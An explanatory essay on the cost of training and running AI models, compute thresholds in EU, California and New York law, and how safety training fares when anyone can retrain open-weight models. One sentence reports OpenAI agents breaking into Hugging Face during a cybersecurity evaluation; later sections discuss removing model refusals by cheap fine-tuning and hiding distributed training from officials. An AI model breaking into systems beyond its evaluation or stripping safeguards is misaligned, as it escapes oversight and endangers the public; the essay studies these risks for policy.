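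AI tools are taking over part of this work. Cursor uses earlier versions of Composer to install the software an environment needs and to check that it runs. That saves engineers' time, but a working environment can still have a grader that is easy to fool.

Behaviour is hard to test reliably for a similar reason. There is no simple way for a computer to check whether a report is honest or a refusal is reasonable, as there is for a sum, so developers often use another AI model as the grader. This is cheaper than paying people, but it requires more computing and adds the grader's biases. Automatic scores can also mislead, as Olmo 3's did on invented facts.

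Developers also need to monitor agents during training. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Lambert, OpenAI later estimated that monitoring its models' written reasoning takes about 20% as much computing as running the models.

The scarcest staff are those who can make all these pieces work together. While working on Olmo 3, Geng and Lambert found that one instruction-tuned version could score lower than another and still end up far ahead after DPO. A team that picks the highest-scoring model at each stage can therefore finish with a worse one. Coordination has become harder in 2026 because several developers now train separate models for different subjects and then use them to train a single final model. Services such as Tinker manage the chips but leave these decisions to the customer.

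### The falling cost of running a model

Much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into running models, because the model in training has to attempt each task and other models may have to grade the attempts. The cost of running a model also determines who can use it afterwards. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of doctoral-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

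*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) measures the decline in price since 2023 on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and rougher evidence suggests a similar rate back to 2021. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another. Epoch AI's own estimate in February 2026 was 5-fold to 10-fold, but it warned that distilled models do especially well on benchmarks and can be more brittle elsewhere.

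A 13-fold fall would not make reinforcement learning 13 times cheaper, because much of the saving comes from replacing a large model with a smaller one that gets the same score. A developer who wants to improve the large model still has to run it. Cheaper chips and more efficient software reduce the cost of running it, and smaller models can make grading and synthetic data cheaper. At the frontier, longer tasks and larger training runs have added more to costs than these savings have removed.

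Users who only want an existing level of ability get the full benefit of falling costs, most of it early. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a new level of performance at first falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. A high running cost therefore keeps a new ability from most people only briefly, if someone is willing to sell or release a cheaper model that has it.

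## Laws and rules triggered by training compute

The main laws on advanced AI in the European Union, California and New York apply to a model once its training has used more than a set number of FLOP. Companies that spend billions on computing pass these thresholds, while someone who retrains an open-weight model for a few hundred dollars stays far below them, as lawmakers mostly intended. The laws differ on whether anyone else is responsible for what that person does to the model.

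### Two thresholds in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places duties on the *provider* of a *general-purpose AI model*. A provider is a company or person that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges. A general-purpose model is one that can do a wide range of tasks competently. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a numerical test, which the Act itself lacks. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

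The Commission chose 10²³ FLOP because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. Some models above the threshold still fall outside the definition, such as a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech.

At this level, providers must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers of free, open-source models can skip the documentation but not the copyright policy or the summary.

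The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models and therefore poses *systemic risk*, meaning possible large-scale harm to, for example, public health or security. The provider must tell the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching this threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider must also test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. Open-source models are not exempt. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in this category if it judges the model equally capable or influential.

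A provider can argue that its model is less capable than the threshold suggests, but the Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason for removing a model from the category. A model that refuses to explain how to make a toxic gas is therefore in the same legal category as one that answers.

A provider's own later training counts towards the total. The Commission wants providers to include nearly all computation that adds to a model's abilities, so a company whose pretraining stayed below 10²⁵ can cross the threshold through reinforcement learning. The computation used to generate private synthetic data counts too. If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best 10, it must count the computation for all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments, the training of reward models, and the training of a stronger model whose outputs it used for distillation.

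These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

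The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to give companies more time to prepare for separate rules on high-risk uses of AI. The amendment did not suspend or delay the duties on general-purpose models, according to the law firm Steptoe in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The Commission can itself change the 10²⁵ figure as technology develops, but it had not committed to doing so by April 2026 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

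### The one-third test for modified models

The AI Act does not specify when someone who changes another company's model becomes a provider. The Commission considers them a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. It treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as a sign of such a change.

Modifiers often cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute. In that case they use a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

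The usual estimate of training computation shows how much work this requires:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, producing an output takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating the weight updates takes about four more. Full fine-tuning uses the same N as the original training, so N cancels in the ratio of their compute. A modifier must therefore train on a third as many tokens as the original developer did to reach the one-third threshold. One of the small models that the Commission used to set its thresholds was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so a modifier of that model would need 12 trillion.

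Consider the customer who fine-tunes Kimi K2.6 on 100 million tokens for $484. The model uses 32 billion of its parameters for each token, so the estimate is:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

That is about 17 hours on one A100 chip at full speed, though a real job would need several chips to hold the model. LoRA would reduce this figure, but DPO's reference model would add about as much back.

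If the customer does not know how much compute was used to train the original model and that model has systemic risk, the threshold is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 170,000 times what the fine-tuning job used. Reaching it would take training on about 17 trillion tokens, which would cost about $84 million at the same price. Even if the formula counted all of the model's trillion parameters, the threshold would be more than 5,000 times the job's compute.

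The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications would reach the one-third threshold and described it as mainly a rule for the future. At least one company, Cursor, may have exceeded it since. If Cursor used more than five times as much compute on Composer 2.5 as Moonshot used on the base model, it used more than fifteen times the threshold amount.

A modifier who meets the test must document only the changes and the new training data. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission, evaluate the new version and reduce its risks.

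### California and New York

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. Both laws define a *frontier model* as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, point out that the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This matters more now that leading companies have moved more of their computing from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

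Most of the duties apply only to *large frontier developers*, which also have more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* lists each group's duties. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. California allows 15 days for a report and New York allows 72 hours, but both require one within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

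Large developers must also publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. These risks include a model helping someone make a chemical weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Each company sets its own standard for when it has changed a model enough to require new disclosures, and must explain that standard in the plan. Fines reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

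Neither state has an equivalent of the EU's one-third test. A lawyer might argue that anyone who retrains an open-weight model built with more than 10²⁶ FLOP has trained a frontier model. Few such people have $500 million in revenue, so most of the duties would still not apply to them.

Earlier bills in both states dealt with modified models more directly:

| Text | Models covered | Modified versions | Who had most of the duties |
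|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 version | Over 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in computing | A separate covered model if fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Developers of covered models |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 version | Over 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in computing | Models distilled from a frontier model, if computing cost over $5 million | Developers that had spent over $100 million training frontier models |
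| SB 53 and the signed RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Later training counts towards the total | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |

SB 1047 was the only one of these that made the original developer responsible for cheap fine-tuning. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a version fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have counted as a "derivative" of the original. The bill also expressly defined later modifications to include removing safeguards. Before releasing a model, its developer would have had to take reasonable steps to stop it and its derivatives from causing mass casualties or similar harm. The developer could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

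That bill would have required the company planning to publish the chemistry model's weights to consider what the model could do once someone removed the refusal. American officials had applied similar reasoning to encryption products that customers could strengthen.

The final version of the bill added a requirement that fine-tuning cost more than $10 million before the fine-tuned model counted as a separate covered model. The FLOP threshold, 3 × 10²⁵, would have cost about $21 million to reach at Heim and Koessler's 2024 price. Computing prices would therefore have had to halve before the dollar requirement exempted any job that passed the FLOP test. The Kimi job used less than a millionth of the threshold compute.

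Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Critics had objected to the bill's new liability for harm caused by AI, its requirement that developers be able to shut down their models, and its identity checks on cloud customers.

The distillation clause in the June 2025 RAISE bill addressed a way to make a dangerous model that can take far less than 10²⁶ FLOP. But the $5 million spending floor would have exempted anyone who made a capable model from a thousand examples. At Heim and Koessler's price, $5 million would have bought about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Gluck notes that the bill also prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed replaced the distillation clause and the spending tests with California's definitions.

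### The federal rule on model weights

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, the successor to the bureau that ran the encryption limits, published the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required a licence to export the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It exempted published weights, since a licence does little to contain a file that anyone can already download.

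Because of the exemption, the rule would not have restricted anyone fine-tuning an open-weight model. It also would not have stopped a company from publishing a model that it would otherwise have needed a licence to export. Its main use would have been to stop the weights of leading closed models from being sent to foreign data centres or buyers without official approval.

The government never enforced the rule. In May 2025, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. It formally did so on 19 November 2026 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which deals mainly with foreign access to chips.

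### Why small modifiers are exempt

Lawmakers had practical reasons not to regulate developers who make only small changes to a model. Many European businesses adapt existing models instead of building their own. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that those making small changes should not be "unduly burdened". A shop that fine-tunes a model to answer questions about deliveries would gain little from writing a summary of its training data. If the rules covered such developers, regulators would also have to supervise thousands of them, most of them harmless.

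The Commission also compared AI models with other products, which EU rules can treat as new after important changes to their performance or purpose. It expects a modification that uses a third of the original model's training compute to have such an effect. That expectation is reasonable, but it does not imply that small modifications, such as removing a refusal, are unimportant.

Lawyers could argue that a small change of this kind is enough to make someone a provider. The guidelines call the one-third test "indicative", and the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that other factors could also show a significant change. But the Commission's FAQ describes the test as the specific circumstance in which a modifier becomes a provider. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

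Orrick also notes that the Commission has not said whether a modifier must add up a series of small changes. The answer matters for a company that keeps retraining the same model for years, but hardly for someone removing refusals, who would have to repeat the Kimi job about 170,000 times to reach the threshold.

### Who answers for a small change

Orrick concludes that when a modification falls below the compute threshold, responsibility implicitly stays with the original provider. But the AI Act does not require modifiers to tell that provider what they changed. Orrick suggests that providers use contracts to require reports, allow audits and restrict certain changes. This could work with a commercial customer that has a reputation to protect. It is much less useful for an open-weight model, because someone who wants to remove the model's refusals is unlikely to report the change.

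Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, including after release, and this duty bears on cheap fine-tuning. The Commission justifies the one-third test partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications, and a regulator could reasonably expect a company to test what happens when someone fine-tunes away its model's safeguards before it publishes the weights. If the company gets this wrong, the Commission can order it to withdraw the model from the market, but downloaded copies will remain.

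For smaller models, perhaps no one has a duty to assess the risk. By the 6ND estimate, an 8-billion-parameter model would need about 208 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, around four times the 50 trillion near the upper end of Lambert's usual range. Unless the Commission designates such a model as having systemic risk, its original provider has only documentation and copyright duties, and someone who fine-tunes it for $44 has no duties under the model rules.

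The American thresholds leave out some much larger models. Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote in October 2025 that DeepSeek's latest models fell below 10²⁶ FLOP, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack or trick into ignoring their safeguards than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. California encourages developers to report serious incidents involving models below the threshold but does not require them to.

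Even a much lower compute threshold would not bring everyone who retrains a model under the European rules. To count as a provider, a person must supply the model to others in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even if they charge nothing. A poisoner who removes the chemistry model's refusal at home and keeps the result to himself would not be a provider, however much compute he used.

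## How fast a fixed compute threshold goes out of date

A compute threshold is fixed, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. A threshold that covers a model when the law passes can therefore miss an equally capable model a few years later, even if nobody is trying to avoid it. How soon that happens depends on the pace of algorithmic progress, and published estimates of that pace differ by a factor of twenty.

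### How long a margin lasts

Suppose that training a model to a given ability takes C₀ FLOP today, and that the requirement falls by a factor of g each year. After t years the requirement is:

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

It has fallen by a factor of R when gᵗ equals R. Taking natural logarithms gives the time:

t = ln R / ln g

California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need a tenth as much after ln 10 / ln g years. Barnett reports values of g between 3 and 60, so this would take between about 2.1 years (g = 3) and 0.6 years (g = 60).

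Each further tenfold fall takes as long as the first. An ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, would take 10²³ FLOP after about four years on the slow estimate and just over one year on the fast one. To keep covering that ability, a regulator would have to lower the threshold to 10²³ FLOP, the level of a typical billion-parameter model, and would then be supervising many small developers.

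Encryption keys lost their protection more slowly than fixed AI compute thresholds do. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, as Blaze and colleagues assumed in 1996, the cost of breaking a 56-bit key takes 16 × 1.5 = 24 years to fall to what breaking a 40-bit key cost at the start. In the formula, R is 2¹⁶, or 65,536, and g is about 1.59. At the rates Barnett gives for AI, the same fall in cost would take about ten years at the slow end and less than three at the fast end.

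The causes also differ. Trying every key of a given length takes the same number of steps in any year, but each step gets cheaper. A FLOP threshold counts operations regardless of their price. It goes out of date because developers need fewer operations to reach the same capability. Encryption users could also respond easily by adding bits to their keys, whereas lowering a compute threshold imposes duties on more people.

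### Why the estimates differ

The estimates in the table below come from Ho and colleagues, from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and from Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects them and adds a best guess. The ranges are 95% intervals for the first three rows and 80% intervals for the last two.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range | Time for a tenfold fall |
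|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 (pretraining only) | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 2.1 years |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | 1.3 years |
| Best guess in the Epoch AI article | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 1 year |
| Scher's overall judgement, 2025 | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 0.8 years |

Every central figure lies inside every other study's range, so the studies contradict each other less than their headlines suggest.

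The figure of 60 comes from one way of averaging Scher's data. Scher combined estimates of training compute for models released between 2023 and 2025 with their average scores on ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores, Scher fitted a line to the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The yearly falls in the compute required ranged from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, with a median of 16-fold and a weighted average of 57-fold, which Scher rounds to 60. Without the 30,000-fold result, the same weights give an average of about 25-fold.

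That extreme result starts with xAI's Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score level about a week later with much less estimated compute, and Scher concedes that methods did not improve tenfold in a week. But the compute needed to reach that level still fell steeply when Scher left Grok 3 out. A simpler comparison also suggests a high rate. The Chinese model Qwen3-30B-A3B outscored the older Qwen2.5-72B after seven and a half months with about a tenth of the training compute, which is roughly a 40-fold reduction a year, though for a single pair of models.

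Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher measures *catch-up*, or how quickly someone can repeat an existing result with less compute. Other researchers study how much improved methods advance the leading models. Catch-up is probably faster, because later developers can train on a stronger model's outputs and already know that the result is possible. Catch-up is the relevant rate for a threshold meant to track a dangerous ability. The 3-fold estimate from 2024 is too low for that purpose because it leaves out post-training.

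Poor data adds to the spread. As the Epoch AI article explains, companies often do not publish their training compute, and models soon score so highly on a benchmark that it stops distinguishing them. Developers also train for well-known benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is. An earlier paper by the same author assumed that all companies use equally good methods at any given time, and Whitfill showed that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high.

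*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay revised in February 2026, compares three sources, which imply that the compute requirement halves every 8, 6 and 7.5 months respectively, or falls about 3-fold to 4-fold a year. The second figure is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third comes from the falling price of using open models, so their agreement with the first only weakly confirms it.

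The formula also treats g as the same for everyone, but there is evidence that g depends on the size of the training run. According to MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, most of the past decade's efficiency gains in pretraining came from a few changes that help more as compute increases. In one of the group's comparisons, the transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern holds, developers with little compute gain less from better methods than the formula implies, and they take longer to reach a given ability. But the group ran experiments only up to 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated the results to runs 100,000 times larger.

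Better training data may have the opposite effect. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using public methods and public collections of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better text reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better model designs and training methods reduced it a further 3.7-fold. Together, the gains come to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, which is lower than any central estimate in the table. The experiments used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP and left out post-training. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of text matters most for small models, which have little capacity to spare. If so, better data would help the developers a threshold is most likely to miss.

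### Faster pretraining in 2026

Most of these estimates use data from 2025 or earlier, and progress may have sped up since. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on a sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

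This does not mean that g has risen sevenfold, because loss also falls when a company trains with more compute. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied the accumulated research and spare computing power together. If so, part of the jump will not repeat.

The earlier part of the curve fits this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. Mowshowitz also reports, but doubts, Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI does acknowledge that its sample of code was small. The figures are a good reason to distrust the slowest estimates for 2026,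 but they don't provide a replacement estimate.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published them to support a different kind of limit. He proposed that companies agree on levels of loss and not train past each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A limit on loss would not go out of date when methods improved, because loss measures the result of pretraining, whereas compute is only an input. It would still not cover training after pretraining, as Kaplan objected in his reply for Anthropic. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on the same index of ability. Lorica adds that such a limit would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead.

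### Gaining ability below the threshold

A developer can also stay below a threshold by building on training that it doesn't have to count. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises four ways to do this that Pistillo and Villalobos identified, including fine-tuning an existing model, reusing parts of existing models (such as attaching one model's image-processing component to another), and expansion, or enlarging a trained model and continuing to train it. In these three cases, another developer may already have done most of the computation.

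Distillation uses earlier training less directly, by training a smaller model on a stronger model's outputs. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's measured ability with 3% of the compute. Studies of algorithmic progress usually count only the compute used to train the smaller model, so distillation makes methods appear to improve faster than they do.

Pistillo and Villalobos's fourth gap is *inference scaling*, which means using more compute each time the model runs. The model may reason at greater length, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. Ansari suggests that this extra compute might let a model trained with only 10²⁴ FLOP do a task that would otherwise require one trained with 10²⁶, though those numbers are illustrative, not measured. None of the EU, American and British measures that Ansari compares attaches duties to compute used after training.

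Inference scaling differs from the other gaps because someone has to pay for it with every use. Barnett expects that if dangerous results took a great deal of compute, users might need large clusters of chips that officials could already be monitoring. Scher thinks the cost will usually be too low to stop anyone, and cites a study in which AI models developed working software exploits for about $24 each. The two positions are compatible, because how often someone needs an answer matters as much as its price. A hundredfold increase in running costs matters more to a company that wants a model to do office work all day than to a poisoner who needs one correct recipe.

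### Training across many sites

Regulators have mostly assumed that frontier training takes place in large data centres, which are hard to hide. Newer methods let groups of chips in different places train the same model with much less communication between them. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, separate *distributed* training, in which one organisation coordinates several distant sites, from *decentralised* training, in which volunteers contribute chips and nobody is in charge. They emphasise that neither reduces the compute a model needs. The threshold figure therefore remains as meaningful as before, but officials have more difficulty discovering who has passed it.

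Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated the hardware cost of distributed training for a developer hiding from a government actively searching for it. The cost would be about $1.6 million for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, $31 million for 10²⁵ and $3.8 billion for 10²⁶.

The cost climbs steeply because spreading out a larger run wastes more of its computation. Rahman estimates that the largest run would produce a model only as good as one trained efficiently in a single data centre with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a fifth of the compute. The equivalent for the 10²⁵ FLOP run is 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. These results extrapolate from much smaller experiments, and better methods could lower the costs.

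The price matters most for proposals stricter than any current law. Rahman tests the hardware limits in a proposed international agreement that would ban pretraining above 10²⁴ FLOP. Many companies could spend $1.6 million to break that ban, but few could spend $3.8 billion, and even fewer could keep a purchase that large secret from employees, chip suppliers and accountants, whom Rahman wants regulators to use as sources of evidence.

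Under present rules, a dishonest developer would not need to go to this trouble, because it could report less computing than it used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the EU, American and British schemes all relied on companies' own reports of their computing, with no independent technical check.

### Using a threshold as a filter or a barrier

The computer scientist Sara Hooker has made one of the broadest criticisms of compute thresholds. In Ansari's summary, she argues that thresholds rely on a stable relationship between training compute and ability that the evidence does not support. More compute does not always bring more risk, because risk also depends on how people use a model. Ansari agrees that training compute no longer determines ability at the frontier, but still considers thresholds useful for deciding which models to examine.

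Defenders of thresholds, including Heim and Koessler, mostly claim no more than that. In work separate from the list of gaps, Pistillo and colleagues accept thresholds as a practical tool if regulators also test models and monitor them after release. Erben and colleagues propose a framework for measuring training compute under the EU's AI Act and updating the Act's threshold. They recommend raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it regularly. Ansari considers their framework the most technically detailed defence of thresholds.

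The compute used to train the leading models has doubled about every six months, which means it quadruples each year. At that rate, the largest training runs grow from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP in about 20 months, and a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer at the frontier. A regulator who wants to watch only the leading models has to raise the threshold, but the same threshold cannot also serve Barnett's purpose for long. Barnett wants to prevent anyone from training a model with a particular dangerous ability, and recommends lowering the threshold because the compute needed to train such a model keeps falling.

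Algorithmic progress alone will eventually defeat a threshold used as a barrier, because it lets someone train a model with the forbidden ability using a permitted amount of compute. A threshold used as a filter only needs to catch the first models with a new ability, which will usually come from the companies that spend the most. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times California's threshold. On Barnett's range, officials then have between seven months and two years before a developer could train an equally dangerous model without reaching the threshold. They can use that time to prepare defences or change the law if they test the first model and recognise the danger.

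Fine-tuning, reuse and distillation also weaken a barrier more than a filter. All three start from an existing model, and if that model was large enough to matter, the filter should already have caught it. But they can shorten the warning considerably, since a developer who starts from a published model may not have to wait for algorithmic progress. Because of inference scaling, evaluators need to change their tests to give a model as much computing time as a determined user would, or they will underestimate what it can do.

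Hooker's criticism is harder to answer, because if a small, specialised model can be more dangerous than a large general one, a filter based on size will miss even the first such model. The American executive order of 2023, revoked in January 2025, tried to deal with one such case. Rahman notes that it required reports on most models only above 10²⁶ FLOP but set the threshold at 10²³ for those trained primarily on biological sequence data. Officials can add special thresholds for dangers they have foreseen, but for other dangers they would need a way to find models that does not depend on compute.

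A filter also works only as well as the tests it relies on. If a company plans to publish a model's weights, those tests have to cover a version of the model with its refusals removed.

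## Safety training when anyone can retrain a model

Whoever trains a copy of a model last decides how that copy behaves. When preference fine-tuning was expensive, that was nearly always the developer. Now that fine-tuning a small model costs a few hundred dollars, it could also be a school that wants the model to refuse more requests, or someone who wants its help to poison a person.

### Cheap training works in both directions

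A small company that builds a homework helper on an open-weight model can now set its own safety rules instead of accepting the original developer's. It can write rules suited to children, have another AI model judge which of two responses follows them better, and train the helper on those judgments. This is most useful when the original safeguards are weak. British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, in 2026. According to TechInformed, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking tasks.

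Anyone who holds a model's weights can also train it in ways that weaken its safeguards. Research has found that modest further training can be enough, sometimes even when the person doing it has no harmful purpose. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, explains that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain in the model.

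The homework company protects only the people who use its own version. Someone who weakens a model's safeguards can publish the result, and a poisoner needs to find only one such copy. Cheap safety training can therefore make most of the models in everyday use safer, but it does not keep a determined person away from an unsafe one.

### What a duty to apply safety training achieves

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. That year CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called its Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects companies to test and secure advanced models. The European Commission says the chapter concerns only the few providers whose models pose systemic risk. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the chapter lists fine-tuning a model to refuse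 harmful requests among the measures these providers should consider.

Cheap post-training makes this measure easy to adopt, even for companies far smaller than those the code is aimed at. A company can also easily demonstrate compliance by sending the model a list of harmful requests and counting the refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, points out that developers of open-weight models had often assessed possible harm this way. The refusal count describes only the released version. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. That score measures the model's tendency to refuse, which other people can change, and not its ability to answer.

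Requiring safety training still protects people who use a model as published, including a teenager who asks a dangerous chemistry question out of curiosity. But it does little to stop someone willing to retrain the model, so a regulator who uses refusal rates to measure danger will misjudge open-weight models.

Another measure in the code is phased access, in which a provider first offers a model to registered users through its own servers and opens it further if monitoring goes well. If the weights will be released, this phase is the developer's last chance to correct a mistake, and it can be short. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, available through its own service on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, twelve days later.

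### Safeguards on a hosted model

Besides relying on safety training, operators of hosted models run filters that check requests and answers. These filters are separate from the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that a developer can publish the same filters alongside an open-weight model, but anyone running the model can switch them off.

A host can also correct its mistakes. In April 2025, OpenAI went back to the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have recalled copies of the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

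Customers of a hosted fine-tuning service can also weaken safeguards, and some of the research on this used such services. But the operator can test the customer's version before deploying it and keep filters running around it. A service that fine-tunes open-weight models has less control, because a customer whose job it rejects can download the same model and train it elsewhere.

### Testing an altered model before release

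A developer that expects other people to alter its model can alter a copy first and measure the result. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues tried to estimate the worst a skilled adversary could achieve with the model in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed the adversary could spend a seven-figure sum on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

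The altered model was more capable in biology than the released one, but overall it stayed below o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of risk in both biology and cybersecurity. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss was slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

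This is far better evidence than a refusal rate, because it concerns the kind of model an attacker would use. But it shows only the minimum the model can do, since someone else may find a better way to draw out its abilities. The weights also stay in circulation while methods improve and computing gets cheaper, so it becomes easier every year to match what an adversary could do in 2025.

OpenAI altered its own model, gpt-oss, but tested other open models as published. The comparison therefore underestimated what the other models could do and, if anything, exaggerated how much gpt-oss added.

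Using such comparisons to decide whether to release a model is a more serious problem. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could bring open models to a dangerous level without any single large step. If each of ten new models scores two points higher than the one before, the total rise is 20 points, yet every developer can truthfully say that its own model added little. Wallace and colleagues recommend that developers also consider the absolute level of risk. They add that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continues at a similar pace.

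### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Since a refusal leaves the knowledge in place, some developers try to prevent the model from acquiring it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on the full collection and others after removing documents related to biological threats.

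The filter had two stages. A simple program searched each document for terms on a list of suspicious words and accepted those with fewer than two. This cleared almost 92% of the pretraining documents. A small AI classifier could then check which of the rest were actually about the unwanted topics. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document the program had flagged. Running both stages took less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

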